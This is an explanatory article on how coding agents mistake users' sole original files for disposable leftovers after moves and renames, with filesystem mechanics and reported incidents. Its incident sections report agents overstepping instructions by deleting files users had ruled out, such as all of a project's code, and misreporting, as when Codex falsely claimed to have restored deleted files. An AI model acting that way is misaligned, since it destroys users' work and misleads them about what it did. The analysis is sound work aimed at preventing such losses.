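# How Coding Agents Lose Track of Which Files Are Originals After Moves

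## What move, rename and copy do to a file

Coding agents sometimes delete the only copy of a user's work while tidying up after a task. This can happen when an earlier step moved the user's files into a temporary folder and the agent later clears that folder as though it held duplicates.

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by issuing commands and file edits, seeing each result before it chooses the next step. The model produces only text, so a surrounding program, called the harness, runs the commands on the user's machine, returns their output and requests the user's permission when the settings require it. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. A tool call is a short structured message from the model to the harness that names a tool, such as a command shell or a file editor, and supplies its input. To move a file, an agent will typically send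 the shell a command like `mv interview.wav work/`. The harness runs it and returns whatever `mv` printed, which is normally nothing if the move succeeded. This indicates that the command did not fail, but the agent has to infer from its knowledge of `mv` whether the disk now holds one copy of the interview or two.

### Originals, sole copies and derived files

A researcher has forty recorded interviews in a folder named `recordings` and asks an agent to convert them to a smaller audio format. The recordings are originals, meaning files whose content the user made or supplied and the agent could not produce again. The compressed versions are derived files, since anyone with the recordings can produce them again. If the agent creates a folder named `work` for files that are partway through the job, that is an intermediate folder, as is any other working, staging or temporary folder.

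A sole copy is the only remaining file with a given content, whatever its name or folder. An interview backed up on another drive is an original but not a sole copy, so if it is deleted, the researcher has to restore it from the backup. A compressed file that exists only once is a sole copy, but recreating it takes only a few minutes of computing. Deletion is dangerous when the file is both an original and a sole copy.

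A file can also change category without anyone moving it. If the researcher corrects an automatic transcript by hand, the transcript stops being a derived file, because running the software again would not restore the corrections. If the researcher deletes the first recording and keeps a byte-for-byte duplicate, the duplicate becomes the original.

### Names and data

A filesystem is the way an operating system arranges files on a volume, which is a disk or a section of one. On Linux and macOS, it stores a file's name separately from the file's data and metadata. Each file has an inode, a record of metadata such as owner, size and timestamps, which also points to the file's data. An inode and its file are on the same filesystem and device, according to the Linux Programmer's Manual page *inode*. Each inode has a number that is unique within the volume. Names are stored in directories (folders),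 which are lists of directory entries, each pairing one name with one inode number. The file `interview.wav` is "in" `recordings` if `recordings` has an entry with that name.

More than one directory entry can point to the same inode, so the inode stores a count of them, called the link count. An ordinary file has a link count of 1.

NTFS, the usual Windows filesystem, works in much the same way. Every file has a record in a master file table and a file ID, which is the counterpart of the inode number. According to Microsoft's *Appendix B*, a list of how its products behave, NTFS builds the ID from the record's position in the table (48 bits) and a sequence number (16 bits). Microsoft's *BY_HANDLE_FILE_INFORMATION structure (fileapi.h)* explains that this ID and the volume's serial number together identify a file on one computer. The structure also includes the number of links. Unlike an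 inode, an NTFS record also stores the file's name, along with a second set of timestamps. Directories still hold their own entries. *About directory management*, a Microsoft overview, describes a table that gains an entry when a file moves in and loses one when somebody deletes the file.

A file's first name is a link like any later one. All its links have equal status, and the filesystem does not record which came first. Older editions of POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, treated "link" as a synonym for "directory entry" and defined a hard link as a relationship between two entries for the same file, as Clare noted in *Definitions of Link and Hard Link don't match some usage*, a request to tidy up the wording.

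### What each operation changes

The Open Group (2024), which publishes POSIX, specifies that the `rename` call "shall change the name of a file". The call removes one directory entry and makes another for the same inode, leaving the data where they are. The standard requires this to be atomic, meaning that it happens completely or not at all. Moving a file between two folders on one volume is the same operation, so the filesystem handles renaming `interview.wav` to `interview_old.wav` the same way as moving it to `work/interview.wav`.

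Moving a ten-gigabyte recording within a volume takes no longer than moving a text note, so a user won't notice a delay when a large original moves. Renaming a folder changes the path of everything beneath it but not the inodes of the files inside. POSIX requires write permission on the two directories that lose and gain the entry, not on the file, so marking the recordings read-only does not stop an agent from moving them. If an entry with the new name already exists, `rename` replaces it, and the file that had that name can be lost.

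A directory entry on one filesystem cannot point to an inode on another, so `rename` normally fails with the error code EXDEV when the old and new names are on different filesystems. According to the GNU manual, `mv`, in the version found on most Linux systems, then copies the file as if by `cp -a`, which preserves as many attributes as it can, and removes the source once the copy has succeeded. If the copy fails, `mv` deletes the partial result at the destination. A move of several directories can still stop partway. In GNU's example, the first of three directories copies successfully and the second does not, so the first ends up on the new filesystem and the other two stay on the old one. The `--no-copy` option makes `mv` report an error instead of copying and deleting.

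Windows can also move a file by copying it and then deleting the original. Microsoft's *MoveFileExA function (winbase.h)* describes a flag that allows this when the destination is on a different volume. If the copy succeeds but the deletion fails, the function still reports success and leaves the source file in place. The return value therefore doesn't show whether one or two copies remain.

The difference between the two kinds of move can matter when files go to a temporary folder. On some Linux distributions, `/tmp` is a separate volume held in memory. An agent that moves the recordings there copies them into memory and deletes them from the disk, so the next restart destroys them without any further command.

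Copying a file writes its data to a new file with its own inode and link count. Editing or deleting either file afterwards does not affect the other. Some newer filesystems, including Apple's APFS and Linux's Btrfs, let two copies share storage until one of them changes. This saves space, and deleting one copy still leaves the other intact.

Links can look like copies in a folder listing. A hard link is another directory entry for an existing file. Microsoft's *Hard links and junctions* says that on NTFS, all of a file's names must be on the same volume, and directories cannot have hard links. A change made through one name is instantly visible through the others, and a user may delete the names in any order. A symbolic link is a small, separate file containing a path, which the system follows whenever a program opens the link. If the file is no longer at that path, the link stops working.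 Windows also has junctions, which link directories. A careless recursive deletion can follow a junction into folders outside the one it started in.

Deletion also acts on names, removing one directory entry and lowering the link count by one. The system frees the file's space, making the file inaccessible, only when the count reaches zero and no process has the file open. The Open Group states this rule for a file that a rename displaces. On NTFS, deletion marks the file's record but leaves its timestamps unchanged, as *Reconstructing Timelines* (Bouma, Jonker and colleagues, 2023), a study of how Windows file operations affect timestamps, reports. Recovery software can sometimes rebuild a deleted file from such remains before new data overwrite them. But recovery is unreliable, and `rm`, the usual deletion command on Linux and macOS, does not move files to the desktop's trash folder.

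The table below starts each time from one file with one name and no duplicates elsewhere.

| Operation | Paths to the content afterwards | Independent copies afterwards | If someone deletes the new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename, or move within a volume | 1 | 1 | The content is gone |
| Move across volumes | 1 | 1 (2 if the source survives) | The content is gone, unless the source survived |
| Copy | 2 | 2 | The content remains at the old path |
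| Hard link | 2 | 1 | The content remains at the old path |
| Symbolic link | 2 | 1 | The content remains at the old path, but deleting the old path loses it |

Of these operations, only copying is meant to make a second, independent copy. But the new file looks the same in a plain listing of the destination folder after any of the operations in the first four rows of the table.

### What the metadata preserve

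Suppose the agent, forty steps later, comes across `work/interview.wav` and has to decide what it is. The file's metadata seem a natural place to look. Forensic investigators have long had the same problem, and two groups have measured what each operation leaves behind. Thierry and Müller (2022), in *A systematic approach to understanding MACB timestamps on Unix-like systems*, ran automated tests on Linux, OpenBSD, FreeBSD and macOS, reading a file's times before and after each operation. Bouma and colleagues did the same for every version of Windows from XP to 11, with files from a kilobyte to ten gigabytes, and found no difference between versions, sizes or file types. Their results, together with the manuals, come to this:

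| Operation | Inode number or file ID | Modification time | Creation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename, or move within a volume | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Move across volumes | New | Kept | New on Linux; kept on Windows, FreeBSD and macOS |
| Copy to a new name | New | New with plain `cp`; kept on Windows | New |

OpenBSD is an exception because it does not record creation times at all. The macOS tests used version 10.13 with the older HFS+ filesystem, so the results may not apply to APFS. On Linux, copying a file with Nautilus, a common desktop file manager, keeps its modification time, but copying it with plain `cp` does not. Unix-like systems also record when the inode itself last changed. A rename updates this time on all the tested systems except macOS. Changing permissions also updates it, so a new value is only weak evidence that a file was moved.

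Extended attributes, which are small named values that a program can attach to a file, survive a rename because they belong to the file and not to its name. GNU `mv` also always tries to preserve them when it moves a file to another volume. On Windows, according to Microsoft's reference page for the CopyFile2 function, a copy keeps extended attributes and alternate data streams (extra content stored under the same file name), but not security attributes. Microsoft's page on moving files says that a file moved across volumes also loses its old access rights and gets the defaults of its new directory. If someone writes a tag saying where a file came from, an extended attribute could therefore hold it.

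### Why none of it marks the original

Treating the file with the earliest creation time as the original is an appealing rule, and it works for a simple copy on Windows. The duplicate gets a new creation time but keeps the old modification time, so it appears to have been modified before it was created. Microsoft's *Description of NTFS date and time stamps for files and folders*, a 2007 support article that the company has since withdrawn, gave essentially this rule, stating that copying a file changes its created date and moving it does not.

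On Linux the rule can give the wrong answer. According to Debian's edition of the inode manual page, the system sets a file's creation time when it creates the file and never changes it afterwards. A recording that `mv` has moved to another volume therefore has a creation time from the moment of the move and a modification time from the day of the interview. That pattern marks a duplicate on Windows, but here the file is the only copy. `cp -a` leaves the same pattern on a real duplicate, because `mv` across volumes does the same copying. The two cases differ in whether the source still exists, which the new file's timestamps don't show.

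Windows has a feature called file tunneling. When a program renames or deletes a file, Windows keeps some of its metadata for a short time, 15 seconds by default, and gives the old creation time to any new file that appears under the old name during that time. Microsoft introduced this for programs that save a document by writing a new file and swapping it in for the old one. But Bouma and colleagues point out that Windows does not check whether the program is doing that. If an agent renames `interview.wav` to `interview_raw.wav` and within a few seconds writes a compressed `interview.wav` in its place, the compressed file gets the original's creation time.

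Ordinary editing also changes a file's timestamps. Thierry and Müller tested fifteen text editors on Linux and found that several, including Emacs, gedit and Vim in its usual configuration, save by writing a new file and replacing the old one with it. All the timestamps are then new, including the creation time, so a chapter begun three years ago can appear to have been created this morning.

The inode number is a better way to track a file. It stays the same through every rename within a volume, so anyone who recorded it beforehand can recognise the file under a new name. It doesn't show whether the file is an original, because copies have inode numbers too. A file also loses its old number when it moves to another volume or when an editor saves by replacing the file. Microsoft warns that filesystems on Windows can reuse a file ID after the file is deleted, so a recorded ID may later match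 an unrelated file.

The link count is easier to misread because it counts a file's names, not the copies of its content. A copy is a separate file with its own count of 1, so the last surviving recording and the tenth redundant duplicate both show a count of 1. A count of 2 doesn't mean the content is backed up, because both names lead to the same data and an edit through either one changes what both show.

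One NTFS feature, the object ID, comes closer to a mark of origin, because the structure that reports it includes a field for a "birth volume". But Microsoft's *FILE_OBJECTID_INFORMATION structure (ntifs.h)* specifies that NTFS assigns an object ID to a file only when a driver or an application asks for one, so many files will have none. Even when the field has a value, it refers only to a volume, so an agent can't use it to distinguish a recording from a conversion it made on the same drive.

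Even a complete set of timestamps is usually consistent with several histories. Bouma and colleagues built a tool that works backwards from a file's present timestamps to every sequence of operations that could have produced them. It returns a tree of possible histories, each ending where later operations have overwritten the evidence. In their measurements, a rename and a move within a volume have identical effects, so the tool cannot tell them apart. Thierry and Müller write that determining with certainty what happened on a machine from a set of timestamps "is in most cases not possible".

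Before an agent deletes a file, it needs to know whether the file is an original and whether it is the sole copy. Better timestamps would not remove the difficulty, because neither fact is a property of the file itself. Whether `work/interview.wav` is an original depends on who made its content and whether anything could make it again. Whether it is the sole copy depends on every other file on every disk the researcher owns, and this can change when somebody deletes another copy, even if `work/interview.wav` stays the same. An agent can show that a file is not the sole copy by finding another file and comparing the contents byte for byte. To learn whether it is an original, the agent needs a record of the earlier steps or an answer from the user.

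## How the only copy gets deleted as a leftover

When an agent clears away a folder at the end of a task, whether the user loses anything depends on the commands that filled it. Suppose a lecturer keeps 40 lecture files, all Word documents, in a folder named `lectures`, and has no backup. She asks an agent to turn them into PDF handouts. On a Mac or a Linux machine with LibreOffice, a free office suite, the agent might use four commands:

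1. `mkdir work` makes an empty working folder.
2. `mv lectures/*.docx work/` moves the lecture files into it.
3. `soffice --headless --convert-to pdf --outdir lectures work/*.docx` writes a PDF of each lecture to `lectures`.
4. `rm -r work` deletes the working folder and everything in it.

| After this command | In `lectures` | In `work` | Copies of each lecture file |
|---|---|---|---|
| `mkdir` | 40 lecture files | Nothing | 1 |
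| `mv` | Nothing | 40 lecture files | 1 |
| `soffice` | 40 PDFs | 40 lecture files | 1 |
| `rm -r` | 40 PDFs | (folder gone) | 0 |

Every command succeeds. The second command creates the risk by moving the only copy of each lecture into a folder that sounds like scratch space. Until the fourth command runs, `mv work/*.docx lectures/` would put everything back. The PDFs can't replace the lost Word documents because they show the pages as they would print, usually without tracked changes and hidden text, and the lecturer can't easily edit them for next year.

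Now suppose the agent uses `cp` in place of `mv` and changes nothing else.

| After this command | In `lectures` | In `work` | Copies of each lecture file |
|---|---|---|---|
| `mkdir` | 40 lecture files | Nothing | 1 |
| `cp` | 40 lecture files | 40 duplicates | 2 |
| `soffice` | 40 lecture files, 40 PDFs | 40 duplicates | 2 |
| `rm -r` | 40 lecture files, 40 PDFs | (folder gone) | 1 |

Both runs end with the same command, and `ls work` just before it prints the same 40 names. The runs differ in their second command, which determines whether `lectures` still has the Word documents. An agent could find out by listing `lectures`. But it has just made 40 PDFs, so it has more reason to check those, and in both runs all 40 are there and each one opens.

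Listing the folders helps even less when the output has the same format as the input. Suppose the lecturer wants the page references in her lectures corrected, and the agent moves the files to `work` and writes corrected versions to `lectures` under the old names. Each folder then contains `lecture01.docx` to `lecture40.docx`, as a folder and its backup would. If the agent dropped a footnote while rewriting a file, the intact version is only in `work`. Copying the files to `work` instead of moving them would not help, because the corrected versions would overwrite the files in `lectures`, leaving the old text only in `work`.

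### When a deletion is safe

A deletion is safe if, for every deleted file, the remaining files include either an independent file with identical content or everything needed to reproduce it. This is a more accurate test than whether the agent moved or copied the files.

After the copy, D is the 40 duplicates in `work` and R includes the 40 lecture files, so the condition holds. After the move, R has only the PDFs. The condition fails for all 40 files because nobody can rebuild the Word documents from the PDFs.

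A common mistake is to rely on a backup that is inside the set being deleted. If `work` contains both `lecture07.docx` and `lecture07_backup.docx`, `rm -r work` deletes both. Derived files such as the PDFs can be regenerated while the lectures exist, but a command that deletes the lectures and PDFs together leaves no way to produce either.

The condition also has to hold at the moment of deletion. If the agent finds that `work` and `archive` have the same contents, it can delete one of them, but the other then holds the only copies. If it has put both folders on a list of duplicates to delete and works through the list without checking again, it deletes both copies.

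"Identical content" means the same bytes. A matching name is not enough, as the corrected lectures show. "Independent" mainly rules out symbolic links into the deleted folder. It also rules out hard links, which is slightly stricter than necessary because a hard link outside the set would keep the data.

Deciding what is reproducible takes more judgement. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, and two of these reports are borderline in different ways. In one, Claude deleted 11 hours of a model's output and restarted the job while the user was asleep. That output was derived, and the machine could produce it again in another 11 hours. In the other, Claude changed a script so that it automatically deleted 50 vocal samples that a user had spent seven sessions curating. Like the hand-corrected transcript,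 the selection was original work even if software made the sounds.

The condition protects content, but an agent that meets it still needs permission to delete. If the lecturer wants her old drafts permanently deleted, a deletion that fails the condition is what she asked for. The condition matters when an agent tidies files on its own initiative, because the user has no reason to expect that anything will disappear.

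With 40 files, it is quick to check by running `diff -rq work lectures`, which compares the two folders file by file. If the files were moved, it prints 40 lines that begin "Only in work", and if they were copied, it prints none. In the page-reference example, it reports that the files differ. The command matches files by name, so it treats a duplicate under another name as missing, which only makes the agent more cautious.

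### Why the folder looks disposable

An agent is unlikely to run such a check on a folder that it already takes for rubbish, and several cues can make a folder look like rubbish. The most obvious is its name. The agent chose the name `work` when the folder was empty, so the name reflects what the agent planned to do there, and it stays the same even once the folder holds the only copies of 40 lectures. Names like `tmp` and `old` have the same weakness.

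The name `backup` is worse, because it suggests that the real files are somewhere else. Git, the version-control system that most programmers use, stores a project's history in a folder named `.git`. Zhong and colleagues list a report that Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, deleted a folder named `.git.bak` during a clean-up. This erased the project's local history, which could be recovered only from a ZFS filesystem snapshot, a saved image of an earlier state of the disk. If someone creates such a folder with `cp -r .git .git.bak`, it is a real backup and can be deleted safely as long as `.git` is intact. Running `mv .git .git.bak` produces a folder with the same name and contents, but it holds the only copy of the history. The one-line summary doesn't specify which of these happened, but the loss is consistent with a rename, or with a copy whose original was later deleted or replaced. Copying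 files and then deleting the originals has the same effect as moving them, and the script in Zhong and colleagues' "deploy" test did this when it left a project's source code in a folder named `staging`.

A suffix on a single file can also mislead an agent. Another Gemini CLI user asked for a comparison of some JSON files and told the agent not to change other files. The agent deleted the user's files ending in `_new.json`. It may have mistaken them for its own leftovers because programs often name their output this way, but the summary doesn't include a reason.

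Agents also tend to clean up after themselves, which is usually a good habit. Users complain when agents leave a mess, and one report in the same collection describes a Claude Code bug that left more than 500 small files a day in `/tmp`. Language models probably learned to clean up from shell scripts, which very often make a temporary folder, use it and delete it at the end. But the person who writes such a script usually plans all three steps together and knows that only scratch files will go into the folder, while an agent chooses its commands one at a time. It may run `rm -r work` an hour after the `mv`, when the move is a single line far back in its context (the text the model can see at a given step) or has dropped out of it.

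A permission prompt doesn't necessarily help. If the harness asks the lecturer to approve `rm -r work`, she sees the same harmless name and has even less reason to suspect it, since she may never have seen the `mv`. Zhong and colleagues point out that approval prompts display commands, not their effects on the disk. Here the command is short and readable, but she still can't tell from it that it will delete 40 lectures.

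The remaining cue is ownership. The agent made `work`, so it can easily conclude that it may delete `work`. That is true of the folder itself, which was empty when the agent made it, but the files now inside belong to the lecturer. File permissions can't prevent the mistake, because the agent runs under the user's account and the operating system records that account as the owner of everything either of them creates.

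A GitHub Copilot user asked it to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. Zhong and colleagues classify this as the model expanding the scope of its task. The agent may have mistaken the code for its own or ignored the limit. Either way, the user was relying on the agent to tell its own files from the user's. An agent can do this reliably by recording each new file as it writes it. A list of the folders it made is not an adequate substitute.

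### Slips and mistaken beliefs

An agent that deletes the only copy of a file may have lost track of the file's provenance, the record of where its content came from and which operations it has been through. Without that record, the agent may mistake an original for a duplicate or a leftover. But agents delete the wrong things for many reasons, and these losses may instead be ordinary deletion errors that happened to hit valuable files.

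Some well-documented losses clearly have nothing to do with provenance. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted a case in which Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac with `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The last item, which should not have been in the command, is shorthand for the user's home directory. Zhong and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Code meant to empty a build folder but ran `rm -rf *` at the top of the project, because its shell had lost track of the current directory after the user interrupted it. In August 2026, a developer lost a 700-gigabyte home directory while testing safeguards against deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the loss to a "variable collision", meaning that a script used one name for two different values.

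These are slips, in which the command deleted something other than what the agent meant to delete. In the lecturer's case, the command deletes the folder the agent meant to delete, but the agent is wrong about what is in it. In cases of disobedience, the agent identifies the files correctly but does something to them that the user ruled out. Zhong and colleagues sort models' wrong actions into wrong goals, wrong scope and incorrect use of tools, and they count unfollowed instructions separately. They have no category for an agent that has lost track of which files are originals, so we can't tell from their labels which of the reported losses happened this way.

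An investigator with the full list of commands can usually check whether a move caused the loss by restoring the disk to its earlier state, replacing each `mv` of the user's files with `cp`, and running the list again. If the originals survive, the loss depended on the move. In Willison's example they would still be lost, because deleting `~/` destroys the home directory however the agent had arranged the files beforehand. The replay isn't conclusive, because an agent that saw different listings might have chosen different commands. It also can't detect a provenance error that involves no move, such as when the agent mistakes an existing folder for one it has just made.

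To find out what the agent took the files to be, an investigator needs to see what it wrote before deleting them. Agents often introduce a command with a line like "Removing the temporary copies". An explanation given afterwards is weaker evidence, because the model may be making up a plausible story from the result. In one report collected by Zhong and colleagues, Codex deleted uncommitted files twice and then falsely claimed to have restored them from Git.

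### Four reported losses

Two of the losses that look most like the lecturer's come from users' GitHub reports about Claude Code, which Zhong and colleagues summarise in a line each. In issue 12851, a user asked Claude Code to reorganise folders and archive any files it couldn't categorise. It deleted those files instead, and the user lost years of teaching resources. The instruction to archive them shows that the user meant to keep them, but the summary doesn't give the commands or mention an intermediate folder.

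Zhong and colleagues class the case as a wrong goal, in which the model deletes what it should archive. They are right if Claude Code ran `rm` on the files in their old places, and provenance is then irrelevant. But the log might show that it first moved the files into a folder with a name like `misc`, sorted the rest and then deleted `misc` as a remnant of the old arrangement. That would be almost the same as the lecturer's case, and the replay with `cp` would save the files. This version is plausible because a reorganisation consists mostly of moves, but it is still a guess.

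Issue 35093 comes closer to showing lost provenance. The user asked Claude to remove a folder only if it was empty. Claude ran `rm -rf` on it although it contained files, which according to the summary "were unique, not duplicates". That wording suggests that someone, probably the agent, had taken them for duplicates. If so, the agent may have reasoned that a folder of redundant copies was as good as empty. If it wrote this before the deletion without having compared the files, that would be good evidence of lost provenance. If the agent never listed the folder and assumed it was empty, it was wrong about the folder's state and had formed no view of where the files came from. If it saw the files, knew they were unique and deleted them anyway, it disobeyed the user but hadn't lost track of which files were originals.

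On Linux and macOS, plain `rmdir` would have carried out this instruction exactly, because it removes only empty folders. It would also have stopped the lecturer's agent. But `rmdir` also fails when a folder holds real duplicates left by a copy, so an agent clearing them has to use another method and will probably go back to `rm -r`.

The third loss dates from August 2026. A developer posted on Reddit that they had asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 for a backup. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent concluded that it had put the backup in the wrong place and ran `rm -rf "/c/Users/harih/"` to remove it, but that path was the developer's own profile folder. The agent replied, "Sorry, typo." This post is the only source for the account. In it, the developer describes losing the "entire drive", while the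 article describes the loss of the profile folder.

Tom's Hardware wrote that "it seemed" the two ways of writing Windows paths had confused the agent. In a Unix-style shell on Windows, `/c/Users/harih` and `C:\Users\harih` are the same folder. An agent that expected the second form might take the first for a stray folder it had made. Like the lecturer's case, this would be an error about provenance, but the agent would have been wrong about who made the folder. Nothing had moved, and copying first would not have helped. Checking the folder's creation date could have exposed the error, since a folder older than the session can't have been made during it.

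Two other readings are possible. The agent may have known where the misplaced backup was and typed the wrong path, as its own word, "typo", suggests. Or the misplaced backup may have been at a confusingly similar path. Many Windows programs interpret `/c/Users/harih` as `C:\c\Users\harih`, a new set of folders at the top of the drive. An agent that tried to remove such a stray folder from a Unix-style shell, using the same path, would target the real profile. A leftover `C:\c` folder would point to this explanation, while a line from the agent about deleting "the backup I just created" at `/c/Users/harih` would fit either version of the path mix-up. The session's transcript may no longer exist, because Claude Code saves transcripts inside the home directory by default.

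The fourth loss had the most press coverage. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of constitutional law notes and went to lunch. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire* reports that Claude deleted a year of lecture notes and his current syllabus, and that Baude later recovered the files through Dropbox. Baude published a screenshot of Claude's message, and Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026) gives a fairly full Chinese version. Claude wrote that it had accidentally deleted the final syllabus for fall 2026 and all the "Class N 2023" notes in the top-level folder, and that the files were not yet restored. It then asked whether Baude could recover them from Dropbox or wanted it to try. In the Polish translation in PC Format's *„Masz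 prawo być zły* (2026), Claude says that recovery was impossible, which is hard to reconcile with its question about Dropbox. Al Watan's *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026) reports that Claude had found one wrong reference, involving pages 484 and 485, and had not made the corrections.

None of this establishes why Claude deleted the files. The message identifies what Claude deleted, but the published versions don't include the command or what Claude took the files to be. The Tom's Hardware headline quotes Claude as blaming its "own carelessness", an apology that would fit almost any error. Sina reports that when someone asked Baude what he had told Claude to do, he replied that the task was only to update page numbers in old class notes. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, notes that the exact model and the interface it used to reach the files are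 not public either.

Several explanations fit the list of deleted files. The 2023 notes may well have been the old set that Baude wanted updated, in which case Claude deleted the files it had been working on. It could have moved them to a working folder and then deleted that folder, as in the lecturer's case. But at least the syllabus was in the older `.doc` format, which an agent normally has to convert before it can read the text. If Claude wrote the converted files next to the originals and then removed them with too broad a pattern, such as `rm *.doc*`, it would have deleted the originals too. That would be a slip rather than a case of losing track of the originals, as would a deletion meant for another folder. The session log would show which of these happened, and Dropbox's record of changes might help, since it can show whether the files moved before they disappeared. Until one of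 these records is public, Baude's loss is not evidence for the mechanism, even though it resembles it.

A synced folder is not an independent copy that makes deletion safe, because Dropbox passes a deletion on to its servers and to the user's other devices. Baude recovered his files because Dropbox keeps deleted files for a time, in storage that an ordinary `rm` cannot affect.

Slips and provenance errors need different safeguards. A rule against deleting anything outside the project folder would have blocked the command with the stray `~/` and probably the one that erased the developer's profile. It would not block `rm -r work`, because the lecturer's agent typed that command correctly and was deleting a folder it had made inside the project. Copying the lectures in the second step, instead of moving them, would have saved them, but it would not have protected the user whose home directory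 was at the end of the list.

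## Moves that overwrite files or rewrite their contents

In the lecturer's case, the Word documents survive the move, and the agent deletes them only when it clears the working folder. Other moves destroy files as they run. This can happen when a command gives several files the same name, or when an agent writes a file's contents out again in a new location instead of moving the file.

### When the target folder does not exist

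Suppose the lecturer asks an agent to put three old lectures, `lecture01.docx` to `lecture03.docx`, in a folder named `archive`. The agent assumes that the folder exists, but it doesn't. The agent then moves the files one at a time with a loop:

`for f in lecture*.docx; do mv "$f" archive; done`

If the last argument to `mv` is an existing folder, the command moves the file into that folder. If nothing has that name, it treats the argument as a new name for the file.

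| After this pass | Files on the disk | Lectures that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Start | `lecture01.docx`, `lecture02.docx`, `lecture03.docx` | 3 |
| First | `archive` (lecture 1), `lecture02.docx`, `lecture03.docx` | 3 |
| Second | `archive` (lecture 2), `lecture03.docx` | 2 |
| Third | `archive` (lecture 3) | 1 |

Renaming `archive` back would undo the first pass. The second pass overwrites lecture 1, because a rename replaces any file that already has the new name. The loop normally prints nothing and exits with a success status. If the agent then runs a plain `ls`, it sees `archive`, just as it would if the folder existed and held all three lectures.

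Small changes to the command make a large difference:

| Command, with `archive` missing | Result |
|---|---|
| `mv "$f" archive` in a loop | Only lecture 3 survives, as a file named `archive` |
| `mv lecture*.docx archive` | An error, and all three files stay in place |
| `mv "$f" archive/` in a loop | Three errors, and all three files stay in place |
| `mv -n "$f" archive` in a loop | Lecture 1 becomes `archive`, and the other two stay in place |
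| `mv --backup "$f" archive` in a loop | Lecture 3 is `archive`, lecture 2 is `archive~`, and lecture 1 is lost |

The second command is safe because several files can't all take one name, so `mv` requires the destination to be a folder. Users tested this on Linux in a Hacker News discussion that the site frontpage reproduces. Moving three files to a name that didn't exist produced an error, but moving one file succeeded without a message. The protection therefore disappears if the wildcard matches only one file.

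The trailing slash in the third command marks `archive` as a folder, so `mv` can't use it as a filename. GNU's `-t` option has the same effect. The `-n` ("no clobber") option stops `mv` from overwriting anything but does not prevent the mistaken rename.

One commenter recommended `--backup` because it keeps files that a move would otherwise overwrite. By default, though, it usually keeps only one earlier version. On the third pass, the backup of lecture 2 overwrites the backup of lecture 1. `--backup=numbered` would keep all three lectures.

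An agent can also create the folder in the same command, as in `mkdir -p archive && mv lecture*.docx archive/`. The `&&` makes the shell run `mv` only if `mkdir` succeeds.

### The Gemini CLI case

The best-known loss attributed to a missing folder happened to Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* dates it to 21 July 2025 and links to Gupta's GitHub report, which includes what he presents as the full transcript. According to Mashable's *Google Gemini deletes user’s code* (2025), Gupta described himself as a "curious PM" (product manager), not a developer. Mashable contacted him through an X profile that matched the GitHub account.

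Gupta had made a separate test folder, `claude-code-experiments`, to compare Gemini CLI with Claude Code. He asked Gemini to rename its current folder to "AI CLI experiments" and move the existing files to "anuraag_xyz project". Gemini replied that it could not rename the folder it was running in. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) reports that Gemini proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there instead.

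Gemini ran `mkdir` and treated the folder as created. It then ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, where `..` is the parent folder, here the desktop. Commenters who read the transcript noted that the project's subfolders were still in place afterwards. Gemini had not expected this and went on to move them individually.

Gupta couldn't find the new folder and asked Gemini to reverse the moves, but its search for the files failed. In its apology, Gemini wrote, "I have failed you completely and catastrophically," and, "I have lost your data." It wrote that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently", that it had misinterpreted the moves as successful, and that it could not search outside the project folder, which was now empty.

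The usual explanation comes from a post by Gupta that has since been deleted, according to Vanlightly's *Remediation*. Gupta wrote that because the folder didn't exist, Windows renamed each file in turn to `anuraag_xyz project`, and each one overwrote the last until only one remained. This is the same process as in the lecturer's loop. WinBuzzer repeated Gupta's explanation as the cause. But Gupta had warned that he had "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows command line and had written the analysis with the help of AI, and he asked experts to check it.

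The explanation is right about single files. Tasmania Green (2025), in *From being moved to being renamed*, posted the output of a `move` command meant to put a document on the desktop. The command ran in the `Pictures` folder, which had no subfolder named `desktop`. Windows printed "1 file(s) moved", but the document stayed in `Pictures`, renamed `desktop` and still 16,238 bytes.

But Gemini used one wildcard command for all the files. According to the built-in help for `move`, reproduced on CodeProject, users can give a new filename only when moving one file. One Hacker News commenter wrote that the wildcard form stops with the error "Cannot move multiple files to a single file".

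Two imitations of the command behave the same way. ReactOS is an open-source system designed to run Windows programs. Its version of `move`, written by Kohl, Olsen and Turner in *move.c*, reports an error before moving anything if a wildcard matches several files and the destination is missing. JP Software, which makes an alternative Windows command shell, documents an error in the same situation. Both support the commenter's account, though neither is Microsoft's code.

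Gupta's post cited Microsoft's page on `move` for the renaming behaviour, but the page doesn't cover a missing folder. It does specify that `move` prompts for confirmation before overwriting a file unless it runs from a batch script. O'Reilly's handbook entry *move* instead mentions a prompt to confirm creating a directory, and another commenter claimed that a wildcard move creates the missing folder.

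The command may instead have run in PowerShell, the newer Windows shell, since Gupta called his transcript a PowerShell conversation. In PowerShell, `move` is another name for Move-Item. According to Microsoft's *Move-Item*, if the destination folder is missing, the first file takes the folder's name and the next one causes an error. Move-Item overwrites an existing file only with the `-Force` option, so the remaining files would stay in place. Gupta's label doesn't show which shell ran the command, because Gemini CLI can be started from PowerShell and still pass its commands to the older Command Prompt.

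Each version of events predicts what Gupta should have found after the wildcard command:

| What happened | Loose files in the project folder | On the desktop |
|---|---|---|
| Each file overwrote the last | All gone | One file named `anuraag_xyz project` |
| Command Prompt refused the move | All still there | Nothing new |
| PowerShell moved one file and stopped | All but one still there | One file named `anuraag_xyz project` |
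| The folder existed and the move worked | All gone | A folder containing the files |
| Reported by readers of the transcript | Apparently all gone | No file or folder of that name |

None of the first four rows matches the last. Under the usual explanation, one file should have survived on the desktop, but a commenter who looked for it in the transcript's listing didn't find it and called its absence "the smoking gun".

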